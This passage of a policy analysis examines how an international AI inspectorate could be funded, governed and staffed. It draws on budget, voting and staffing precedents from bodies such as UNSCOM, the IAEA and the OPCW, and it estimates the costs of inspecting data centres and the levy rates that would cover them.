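An inspected country may refuse to pay for its inspections, as Iraq did. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council made Iraq liable for all the costs of the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which was destroying its weapons. By the end of 1993 UNSCOM had spent nearly $80 million and Iraq had paid nothing, according to Deseret News' *U.N. panel with important task of watching Iraq is nearly broke* (1993). Saudi Arabia, which had good reason to fear Iraq's missiles, had contributed at least $30 million.

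Three years later UNSCOM was still close to running out of money. The UN's *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996) warned that it would have to start shutting down in January 1997. By then UNSCOM had spent almost $120 million, mostly from frozen Iraqi assets. Governments had also lent it aircraft, equipment and experts worth about twice its cash spending, or roughly two-thirds of its total resources. Borrowing experts saved money but made it easier for the CIA to penetrate the inspection teams.

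### A share of Iraq's oil money

Weapons inspections in Iraq gained a new source of money in December 1996, when the UN began letting Iraq sell oil through an account that the UN controlled. The inspectors received 0.8% of the proceeds. Iraq had exported about $65 billion of oil by March 2003, according to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme, so their share comes to $520 million, or about $83 million a year. That is nearly four times what UNSCOM had been spending in cash. Iraq could not withhold the money because the UN deducted it before Iraq received anything. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments, according to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* (2003).

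The inspectors soon had more money than they needed, because they kept receiving 0.8% of Iraq's oil revenue while they were out of the country from December 1998 to November 2002. At the end of 2004 the account held $345.9 million, and the Security Council agreed to return about $220 million of it to Iraq or credit it against Iraq's UN dues, according to the UN (2005). Saddam Hussein had fallen by then, and no one had found the weapons. Despite the agreement, Iraq's ambassador objected to inspectors living "in perpetuity on Iraqi money to do absolutely nothing", The Washington Times (2005) reported.

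A fixed percentage does not change with the amount of work. The Security Council could have lowered the percentage, as it did with the share of oil money that compensated victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. That share fell from 30% to 25% in 2000 and to 5% in 2003, according to UNCC's *The Compensation Fund*. GAO also found that the wider oil programme's controls did not prevent smuggling or kickbacks, and that it was unclear who was accountable.

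Iraq accepted having its revenue put into a UN account only after losing a war and while under sanctions, so no one could do the same with American or Chinese revenue. But an AI body could still copy the method of collecting money before it reaches the inspected party, for instance by adding a charge to the price of advanced chips. A handful of companies make nearly all of these chips, so there would be few payments to check.

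### Patent fees and ships

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, charges inventors a fee to seek patents in many countries with a single application. Fees for this and similar services made up 95% of its income in 2024 and 2025. It finished those two years with a surplus of 224.5 million Swiss francs, including 98.1 million in investment gains, and net assets of 884.3 million. It plans to spend about 885 million over 2026 and 2027, according to WIPO's *Results, Budget, Risk and Performance*. Its net assets would cover about two years of spending at that rate, though some of them are probably buildings.

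WIPO depends so little on governments' dues that no government could close it by refusing to pay. In 2017 it proposed cutting those dues by 10%, to 3.8% of its income (Intellectual Property Watch, 2017). But it relies heavily on patent application fees, which bring in about three-quarters of its income, and by 2018 it was looking for other sources (Intellectual Property Watch, 2018). Fees haven't ended political fights over its budget either. *No Breakthroughs at WIPO* recounts that the United States wanted to remove every reference to the UN's development goals from the latest budget, but the majority kept them.

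Inventors pay WIPO because they want patents. Few companies want an inspection, so fees would fund an AI body only if passing inspection gave companies something valuable, such as permission to buy the newest chips.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, charges governments by activity, basing most of each member's dues on the tonnage of the ships registered there. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands are among its largest contributors despite their small economies, and they can recover the cost from the shipowners who register with them.

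An AI body could similarly charge each member according to the computing power on its territory. Going by the 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, the United States would pay about three-quarters of the bill. Americans might think that unfair, and the body would depend on a single government more than the IAEA or the OPCW ever has.

### A levy on companies

The body could also collect money directly from companies. A good precedent is the international fund that has compensated victims of oil tanker spills since 1978. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay into it in proportion to the tonnage. Governments report the quantities, though the companies themselves owe the money. The United States has never joined and has its own fund.

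An AI levy might apply to spending on new data centres, to the chips already installed or to revenue from AI. AI revenue is the hardest to define, because a search engine or word processor may earn money partly from AI. Spending on new data centres is easier to see but can collapse in a recession. A yearly charge on installed chips would bring in steadier income, and inspectors would already be counting the chips.

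Under that last option, the inspectors' count would determine both whether a company was complying with the treaty and how much it owed. Companies would save money by declaring fewer chips, and the body would earn more by finding more. The sums in the middle case below are small enough that these incentives probably wouldn't matter much.

### The budget, step by step

No one has run an AI inspectorate, so its cost can only be estimated from those of similar bodies. The table gives three cases, which cover the body's own work but not help for poorer countries.

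| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | 50 | 100 | 200 | Assumption |
| Visits to each per year | 2 | 4 | 6 | Low: IAEA average. Others: assumption |
| Total visits per year | 100 | 400 | 1,200 | Sites × visits |
| Visits per inspector per year | 11 | 5 | 2 | Low: IAEA. High: OPCW. Middle: assumption |
| Inspectors | 20 | 80 | 600 | Visits ÷ visits per inspector, with a minimum of 20 |
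| Analysts and technicians | 40 | 160 | 1,200 | Two per inspector, as at the IAEA |
| Average pay | $130,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 | Low: inspectors now. High: AI engineers. Middle: assumption |
| Staff cost, with 40% for benefits | $11M | $101M | $1,260M | The 40% is an assumption |
| Travel and equipment | $10M | $30M | $100M | Assumption |
| Testing laboratory | $20M | $90M | $200M | Middle: British institute. Others: assumption |
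| Administration | $10M | $55M | $390M | A quarter of the costs above |
| **Total per year** | **$51M** | **$276M** | **$1,950M** | |

The number of inspectors needed depends mostly on how long a visit takes. The IAEA's 275 inspectors carry out about 3,000 field activities a year, or about 11 each. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors and approval for 210 industrial inspections in 2026, or about two each. Its inspectors also have other work, in Syria and China, so an inspector who made only ordinary visits could probably do more than two a year.

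The middle case assumes five visits a year for each inspector. An IAEA inspector spends about 51 days a year in the field, so each visit would get ten days of one inspector's time. That would let a team of three stay for a little over three days. In the low case, the IAEA's ratio gives only nine inspectors, too few to cover illness, training and leave, so the table uses 20.

The IAEA's safeguards department has just over two other employees for every inspector, including analysts and people who maintain equipment. An AI body might need more analysts if it relied heavily on remote monitoring, or fewer if software did much of the analysis.

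Pay is a larger problem for an AI body than for nuclear or chemical inspectorates. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put nuclear and chemical inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who work on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An average salary of $300,000 would not match that, but it might attract people who wanted to do the work anyway. Paying $300,000 instead of $130,000 adds about $71 million to the middle case.

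The 40% for benefits covers pensions, health insurance and similar costs. A new body would be wise to set this money aside from the start. The IAEA owes an estimated €409 million in future health insurance for former staff and has saved nothing towards it.

The three cases allow $200,000, $300,000 and $500,000 a site for travel and equipment. This is generous, since the IAEA's whole verification budget works out at about €130,000 a site, but data centres may need monitoring devices that no one has built yet. The money might also pay for better flights for inspectors. According to Di Sario, the IAEA director general's chief of cabinet complained to reporters that people expect inspectors to spend ten hours in economy class and then go straight to a nuclear plant.

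The laboratory in the middle case costs about as much as Britain's AI institute. Administration makes up a fifth of each total, close to the 22% that the IAEA spends on policy, management and administration.

The middle total is close to the €223.7 million (about $257 million) that the IAEA would spend on verification in 2026 if donors paid for everything it wanted to do. This makes the total plausible, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If 200 sites needed quarterly visits, for example, the body would need twice as many inspectors and analysts.

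The low case bases its figures for visits and pay on existing bodies, but nearly 60% of its total goes on a laboratory, travel and equipment, and those costs are guesses. The high case is the least reliable, because its total would fall from $1.95 billion to about $660 million if its inspectors could each make 11 visits a year instead of two. A few trial inspections at real data centres would therefore improve these estimates more than further study of the IAEA's accounts.

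Developing countries may also ask for technical help in return for their votes, as they did at the IAEA. The IAEA's technical help programme is about three-quarters as large as its regular verification budget. Help on the same scale would add about $200 million to the middle case. It could cost far more if members copied the ozone treaty, whose fund for poorer countries is much larger than its secretariat's budget.

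### What the levy would cost companies

In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend roughly $650 billion that year on buildings and equipment, mostly data centres. Some of this has nothing to do with AI, but other companies and countries are also spending heavily. A cautious round estimate of worldwide spending on AI data centres is $500 billion a year.

The levy rate is the budget divided by that spending. For the middle case, it is $276 million ÷ $500 billion, or 0.055%, about five and a half cents on every $100. The rate is 0.01% in the low case and 0.39% in the high case. If spending fell by half, the rates would have to double, but the middle rate would still be only 0.11%.

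A charge on installed chips would be similarly small. If the 100 sites in the middle case had an average capacity equal to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or ten million chips altogether, owners would pay $27.60 per chip each year. Huawei would owe $2.2 million a year for its site at Horinger, which has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s.

AI companies could afford even the high-case budget, so cost is a weak reason for them to oppose an inspectorate. They have much more reason to worry about what inspectors might see.

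### When a large payer stops

Large contributors sometimes stop paying. According to Global Policy Forum, the US Congress cut funds to the UN's industrial development agency, UNIDO, in 1995. The United States, which had been paying about a quarter of the agency's budget, left at the end of 1996.

In the middle case, an AI body would spend $23 million a month. If a member that paid a quarter of its budget stopped paying for a year, the body would lose $69 million, or three months of spending. A three-month reserve would cover the loss if every other member paid on 1 January.

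In practice many members pay late. If the other members pay half of what they owe in January and the rest in October, their January payments cover four and a half months of spending. The body then needs a reserve to cover the remaining four and a half months through the end of September, or about $104 million. With the one-month reserve proposed for the IAEA, it would run out of cash in the middle of June.

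A levy could make this easier if its rules allowed the rate to rise automatically. Suppose companies pay every three months, and those that provide a quarter of the income stop paying. After two payment rounds with reduced income, the rate rises by a third for the remaining companies, from 0.055% to 0.074%. By then the body has lost only enough income to cover a month and a half of spending.

A government can reduce the body's income more than a company can. If the United States blocked the levy on its territory, the body would lose about three-quarters of that income, assuming that spending is distributed across countries in the same way as computing power.

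| What happens in the middle case | Reserve needed | Cost of reserve |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessed contributions:** a payer of a quarter stops, others pay in January | 3 months | $69M |
| **Assessed contributions:** the same, but half the other money comes in October | 4½ months | $104M |
| **Levy:** companies paying a quarter stop, fixed rate | 3 months | $69M |
| **Levy:** the same, but the rate rises after six months | 1½ months | $35M |
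| **Levy:** the United States blocks it, fixed rate | 9 months | $207M |
| **Levy:** the same, but the rate rises after six months | 4½ months | $104M |

A levy therefore protects the body better against a company that refuses to pay, but much worse against the government of the country where most of the companies are. In the last row, the rate for everyone else would also have to quadruple to 0.22%, and companies in Europe and Asia would be paying mostly for inspections of their American competitors.

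Members of existing bodies have been slow to agree on larger reserves. The OPCW spent years rebuilding its reserve after 2016. When the IAEA's secretariat proposed enlarging its fund to one month of spending, the G77 (2026), which represents developing countries, took note and looked forward to consultations. A levy could build a reserve without appealing to governments separately. Raising the middle rate by a tenth, to about 0.06%, would bring in $104 million in less than four years, if the body could keep its surpluses as WIPO does.

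### Industry money and reluctant governments

A compulsory levy at a single rate, with no choice of inspector, gives companies much less influence over their inspectors than banks had over credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. People often cite those agencies when they worry that inspectors will be lenient with the companies that pay them, but banks could choose which agency rated their products and could switch agencies. Large donations from a few AI companies would be riskier than a levy, because those companies could stop giving after an unwelcome report.

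A levy on construction would create a different conflict of interest. The body would earn more when companies built more data centres, so it would lose income if it persuaded governments to slow construction. An agreement that halved construction would halve the body's income just as it had a new limit to enforce. Charging for installed chips would reduce this problem, since the owners of existing data centres would still owe the charge.

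Legislatures may be the greater obstacle. They usually vote on payments to international organisations every year, and a permanent levy would take that power away from them. In 1999 the US Congress agreed to pay off old debts to the UN on several conditions, one of which was that the UN not tax Americans. It made an exception for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which charges fees for its services. A fee for a service may therefore have a better chance in Congress than anything called a tax.

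Governments could collect the levy themselves and pass it on, which would look less like a foreign tax. But they could then withhold the money, which would bring back the problem of unpaid dues.

An AI levy could face US opposition, as a proposed charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions did. When the IMO's members met to vote on the charge in October 2025, the United States threatened its supporters with port fees, visa restrictions and other penalties, and the members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. The United States has only a small merchant fleet, but most of the AI companies and data centres are American, so it would have far more power over an AI levy.

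The founders could limit this dependence by capping any one country's share at 22%, the UN's maximum for a member. In the middle case, companies building in the United States would then pay 0.016% of their spending, and those building elsewhere would pay 0.17%, more than ten times as much. The founders could narrow this gap by raising the US rate, but the body would then depend more on the US government's willingness to let it collect the money.

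## Voting, inspection and hiring rules for an AI body

An AI inspectorate with a secure income could still achieve little if its members can easily stop its inspections or too few of its staff understand AI. The older treaties have very different rules on who can start an inspection, who can block it and who can work as an inspector.

### Who can start an inspection and who can stop it

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, one member can demand a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council (31 of its 41 members) vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. Members are supposed to object only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. A country that abuses this right may have to pay part of the cost.

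Under the test-ban treaty, a country that requests an inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour from a council of 51 (CTBTO, 2023). Again, the two countries involved cannot vote. The council has four days to decide, and inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. To drill or to stay longer than 60 days, they need 26 votes in a further council decision. No one has used this procedure, because the treaty is not in force.

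The IAEA itself requests special inspections, but in practice its board has to approve them, according to an article on Middle East Transparent. Under the *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the board decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting. The agency has formally used its power to request special inspections only twice, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In 1992 Romania invited inspectors to clear up discrepancies from the time of its former dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, and in 1993 North Korea refused to let inspectors in.

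In June 2026, the IAEA board voted to demand that Iran give inspectors access to its nuclear sites. *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that 21 of the 35 members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, ten abstained, and one could not vote because it was in arrears. To compare the three rules, the table applies the same proportions, rounded to whole votes, to an inspection request under each rule.

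| Split of votes | IAEA board of 35: more for than against | Test-ban council of 51: at least 30 for | OPCW council of 41: goes ahead unless 31 object |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in June: 21 of 35 for, 3 against | 21 to 3, approved | 31 for, approved | 4 against, goes ahead |
| The same, but one supporter abstains | 20 to 3, approved | 29 for, rejected | 4 against, goes ahead |
| June reversed: 3 of 35 for, 21 against | 3 to 21, rejected | 4 for, rejected | 25 against, goes ahead |

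Under the test-ban rule, abstaining has the same effect as voting against. Many governments prefer to abstain when great powers quarrel. The American foreign policy think tank FDD (2021) counted 38 frequent abstainers among the OPCW's 193 members and classed 27 as siding with Russia.

The OPCW's rule makes an inspection very hard to block, but acting on the results is harder than getting the inspection. Most other decisions of substance need two-thirds of the whole council, or 28 votes. If members split as they did in June, only about 25 would vote to condemn whatever the inspectors found.

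Winning a vote also does not guarantee inspectors access. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). A month later the agency's Director General was still asking Iran to let inspectors in, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

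If powerful states prefer weak oversight, the chemical rule would suit AI better, because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. The United States or China could probably persuade a few friendly states to abstain, but would struggle to get that many to vote against an inspection. The main objection is that a rival could demand inspections to learn secrets or disrupt a company's work. The test-ban rule, which requires 30 votes in favor, protects the inspected country better, and a government would find it harder to dismiss a request with that much support.

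The test-ban timetable would be too slow for AI, though. An underground explosion leaves physical traces that last well beyond six days, but a company could delete a model in minutes. Even the 12 hours' notice that the chemical convention allows would be too long unless monitoring devices had already made records the company could not alter.

### Why no one has requested a challenge inspection

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. The arms control expert Jonathan Tucker (2002) writes in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that governments weigh the politics, the risk of exposing their intelligence sources, and the chance that the accused country will demand an inspection in return. By 2002, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention but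 had never requested an inspection.

Governments had a stronger case for requesting an inspection in Syria, but they still didn't request one. In *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Trapp (2019) thinks they feared the political risks and worried that a failed inspection would discredit the procedure. In 2013 the council had even agreed that any member could name a suspicious site in Syria for inspection and that the council could not stop the visit, but no one used that right either.

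The OPCW instead sent special missions that the Syrian government had agreed to. These were quick to arrange, but members had never negotiated rules for them or agreed on a standard of proof. That made it easier for Syria and Russia to attack the findings.

The IAEA's special inspections became rare for similar reasons. Its board had decided that they should happen "in rare occasions only", according to an article from Harvard's Belfer Center. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) argued that North Korea's refusal of a special inspection made the agency hesitant to request them elsewhere, including in Syria, where Israel had bombed a suspected reactor. In 2010 the agency's head of inspections, Herman Nackaerts, called special inspections "a normal tool" and wanted to use them more often, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN nuclear agency mulls more 'special inspections'*.

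Governments seem reluctant to use inspections that amount to a public accusation. An AI body could avoid much of this problem by making surprise visits routine. If 100 large data centres each received four visits a year, one of them unannounced, inspectors would make 100 surprise visits a year without accusing anyone. Companies could reasonably complain that this exposed their secrets when no one suspected them of anything. The body would still need a right to challenge, because routine visits would not cover undeclared sites.

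Inspectors also need transport and funding. In an exercise that Tucker organised, experts imagined an American request to inspect a chemical complex in an invented country. The OPCW's council lacked the votes to stop the inspection, but the team needed 30 inspectors and the two airlines flying there each had only ten seats per flight. The OPCW also had no separate fund for challenge inspections, so it would have had to cancel routine visits.

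By May 2025, 51 of the OPCW's members had not told it where inspectors could enter their countries, and 107 had provided no information about which radio frequencies inspectors could use, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). An AI treaty could require members to provide this information before they gained a vote.

### Majority voting and consensus

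Consensus makes it easier for cautious governments to join. Russia, Iran and Pakistan were not among the first members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Trapp notes that voting on decisions in the early years might have made it harder for them to ratify. The OPCW's council therefore decided almost everything by consensus for about 15 years. It also postponed decisions whenever members disagreed, which one observer called a "culture of deferral".

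The full membership of the OPCW tries for consensus too, but it can vote if that fails. In June 2018 it voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation investigate who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Later that year it voted 99 to 27 to adopt a budget that included money for the investigators. Under a strict consensus rule, a single objector could have blocked both decisions, as Russia blocked the plan for the biological convention in 2024.

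Those votes did some damage. Some members said that the investigations amounted to changing the treaty without their consent, and a review conference that year failed to agree on a final document. But the losing side did not leave, and the OPCW still has 193 members. For an AI body, consensus with a vote as a last resort looks better than pure consensus, although losing the United States or China would threaten an AI treaty much more than losing most other members would.

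Founders can also reassure the leading countries by reserving seats for them on the governing body. The IAEA reserves 13 of its board's 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, as Wasil and colleagues describe. Passing a budget takes two-thirds of the votes, or 24 if everyone votes, so the other 22 members cannot pass one alone, though they can outvote the 13 on most other matters. The test-ban treaty also reserves at least a third of each region's council seats for countries with relevant nuclear capabilities.

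An AI body could go further and require that members who together pay two-thirds of the dues approve the budget. If the United States paid 22% and China 20%, neither could block a budget alone, but together they could. This would address the complaint that countries paying very little can spend other countries' money. But it would also let the United States and China, the two countries with the most to inspect, agree to underfund the inspectorate.

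If budget politics is the main reason bodies run short, the rule for what happens when members cannot agree on a budget may matter more than the number of votes required to pass one. If the budget rose automatically with prices and the number of sites, a government that wanted less spending would have to persuade the other members. Finance ministries would dislike this, with some reason, because a wasteful secretariat would get the same automatic increase as a careful one.

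### Changing the rules as AI changes

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, including ones that no one has invented yet. Its lists of chemicals mainly determine where inspectors look. An outdated list therefore leaves gaps in inspections, but the ban still covers the chemicals missing from it.

The lists change slowly. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that was not on the lists. Members agreed to add these agents in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Members had never amended the lists before.

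Such a delay would be much more serious for AI. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given model to a third each year, the same model would need about a twelfth as much after 27 months. A treaty that began with a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to lower it to about 8 × 10²⁴ to cover the same models.

The test-ban treaty makes some changes easier than others. Adding a new monitoring technology requires a full amendment. Changing the number of stations counts as a technical matter and follows a simpler procedure, as long as the countries directly affected agree. The secretariat can rewrite its operating manuals with the council's approval, because they are not part of the treaty. An AI treaty could put its basic prohibitions in the main text, its computing limits in an annex and its test methods in a manual.

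The Montreal Protocol has a faster procedure for tightening its most important numbers, the limits on chemicals it already controls. If consensus fails, two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt the change, provided that the majority includes most of the developing countries and most of the others. The new limits bind all parties after about six months, without another round of ratification. This speed helps explain how the ozone treaty manages with a small secretariat.

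Scientists usually have no vote. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, which has 25 independent members, advises the Director-General, who advises governments. An AI treaty could give such a board more power by letting it propose new computing limits that would take effect after 60 days unless a third of the treaty's members objected. Supporters of fast updates can argue that if what can be overseen depends on the technology, a treaty with fixed limits will cover less of AI every year.

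The case for slower changes is also strong. Legislatures want to know what they are ratifying, and companies plan data centres years ahead. Experts with ties to large AI companies might also favour a low limit because it would burden smaller rivals. A reasonable compromise would let the board lower the limit by at most a factor of three a year and leave larger changes to governments. That would roughly keep up with the improvement in the example, but not with a sudden breakthrough.

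### Hiring and keeping inspectors

Professional staff at the OPCW can normally serve for no more than seven years. With about 100 inspectors, it has to replace around 14 a year, but only 11 new inspectors completed their training in the year to mid-2025. The OPCW told its member states that the limit made it hard to keep the right mix of skills and pass on knowledge. In November 2024 the members let it rehire former inspectors, which it said had a "noticeable positive impact". In March 2025 they also let it open other posts to former staff for another seven years.

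A limit on service also has advantages, because it brings in people with recent experience and stops any group from controlling the secretariat for decades. It may suit AI better than chemistry, because someone who left an AI laboratory seven years ago would have missed most of what matters now. But inspectors who know they must leave may avoid offending a future employer, and for AI specialists that employer would often be a company they inspect. An AI body could allow longer service for people who kept their skills current, and ban departing inspectors from working for an inspected company for a year or two. This ban would make recruitment harder, so the body might have to pay former inspectors while it lasts.

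The nationality of staff matters most to people who think power decides how oversight works, since governments worry about whose citizens enter their laboratories. The chemical and test-ban treaties make competence the main hiring criterion and call for staff from a wide range of countries, but neither sets a fixed quota. Equal national quotas would be impractical for an AI body. The budget's middle case includes 240 inspectors, analysts and technicians, so each of 190 members would get about one post, but most people who have trained the largest models work in a few countries.

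Hiring purely on skill would probably produce a mostly American staff, which China might not trust, and leave poorer countries with little influence. Rules on the nationalities in each inspection team could help. For example, a team visiting a Chinese site might include one American specialist but take its leader and most of its members from other countries. The body could also train people from countries without large AI companies, though they would need years to gain comparable experience.

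Pay may be the hardest problem. In 2026 the OPCW advertised for a director to run its verification division at about $191,000 a year. It reopened the vacancy to attract more candidates, according to its vacancy notice, *Director, Verification (D-2)*. Senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn at least $500,000 a year.

An AI body would not have to match company pay for everyone. It could pay 20 specialists $600,000 each and the other 220 people an average of $200,000. That comes to $56 million before benefits, less than the $72 million that the middle case allows. Governments might object that the specialists would earn more than their ministers, and colleagues might resent them. But if technology limits oversight, the body needs these specialists most, because an inspector who cannot follow a company's training code has to rely on the company to explain it.

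National institutes could lend specialists at little cost to the body, which would also suit people who want a small secretariat. But the specialists' governments would keep some influence over them, and other countries would have reason to object, given the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq. Borrowed experts could do less sensitive work, such as developing tests, while the body's own employees entered the data centres. Those employees would also need protection from their own governments. The test-ban treaty forbids staff to take instructions from any government, but an AI body should also guarantee its staff and director a hearing before dismissal, which Bustani did not get.
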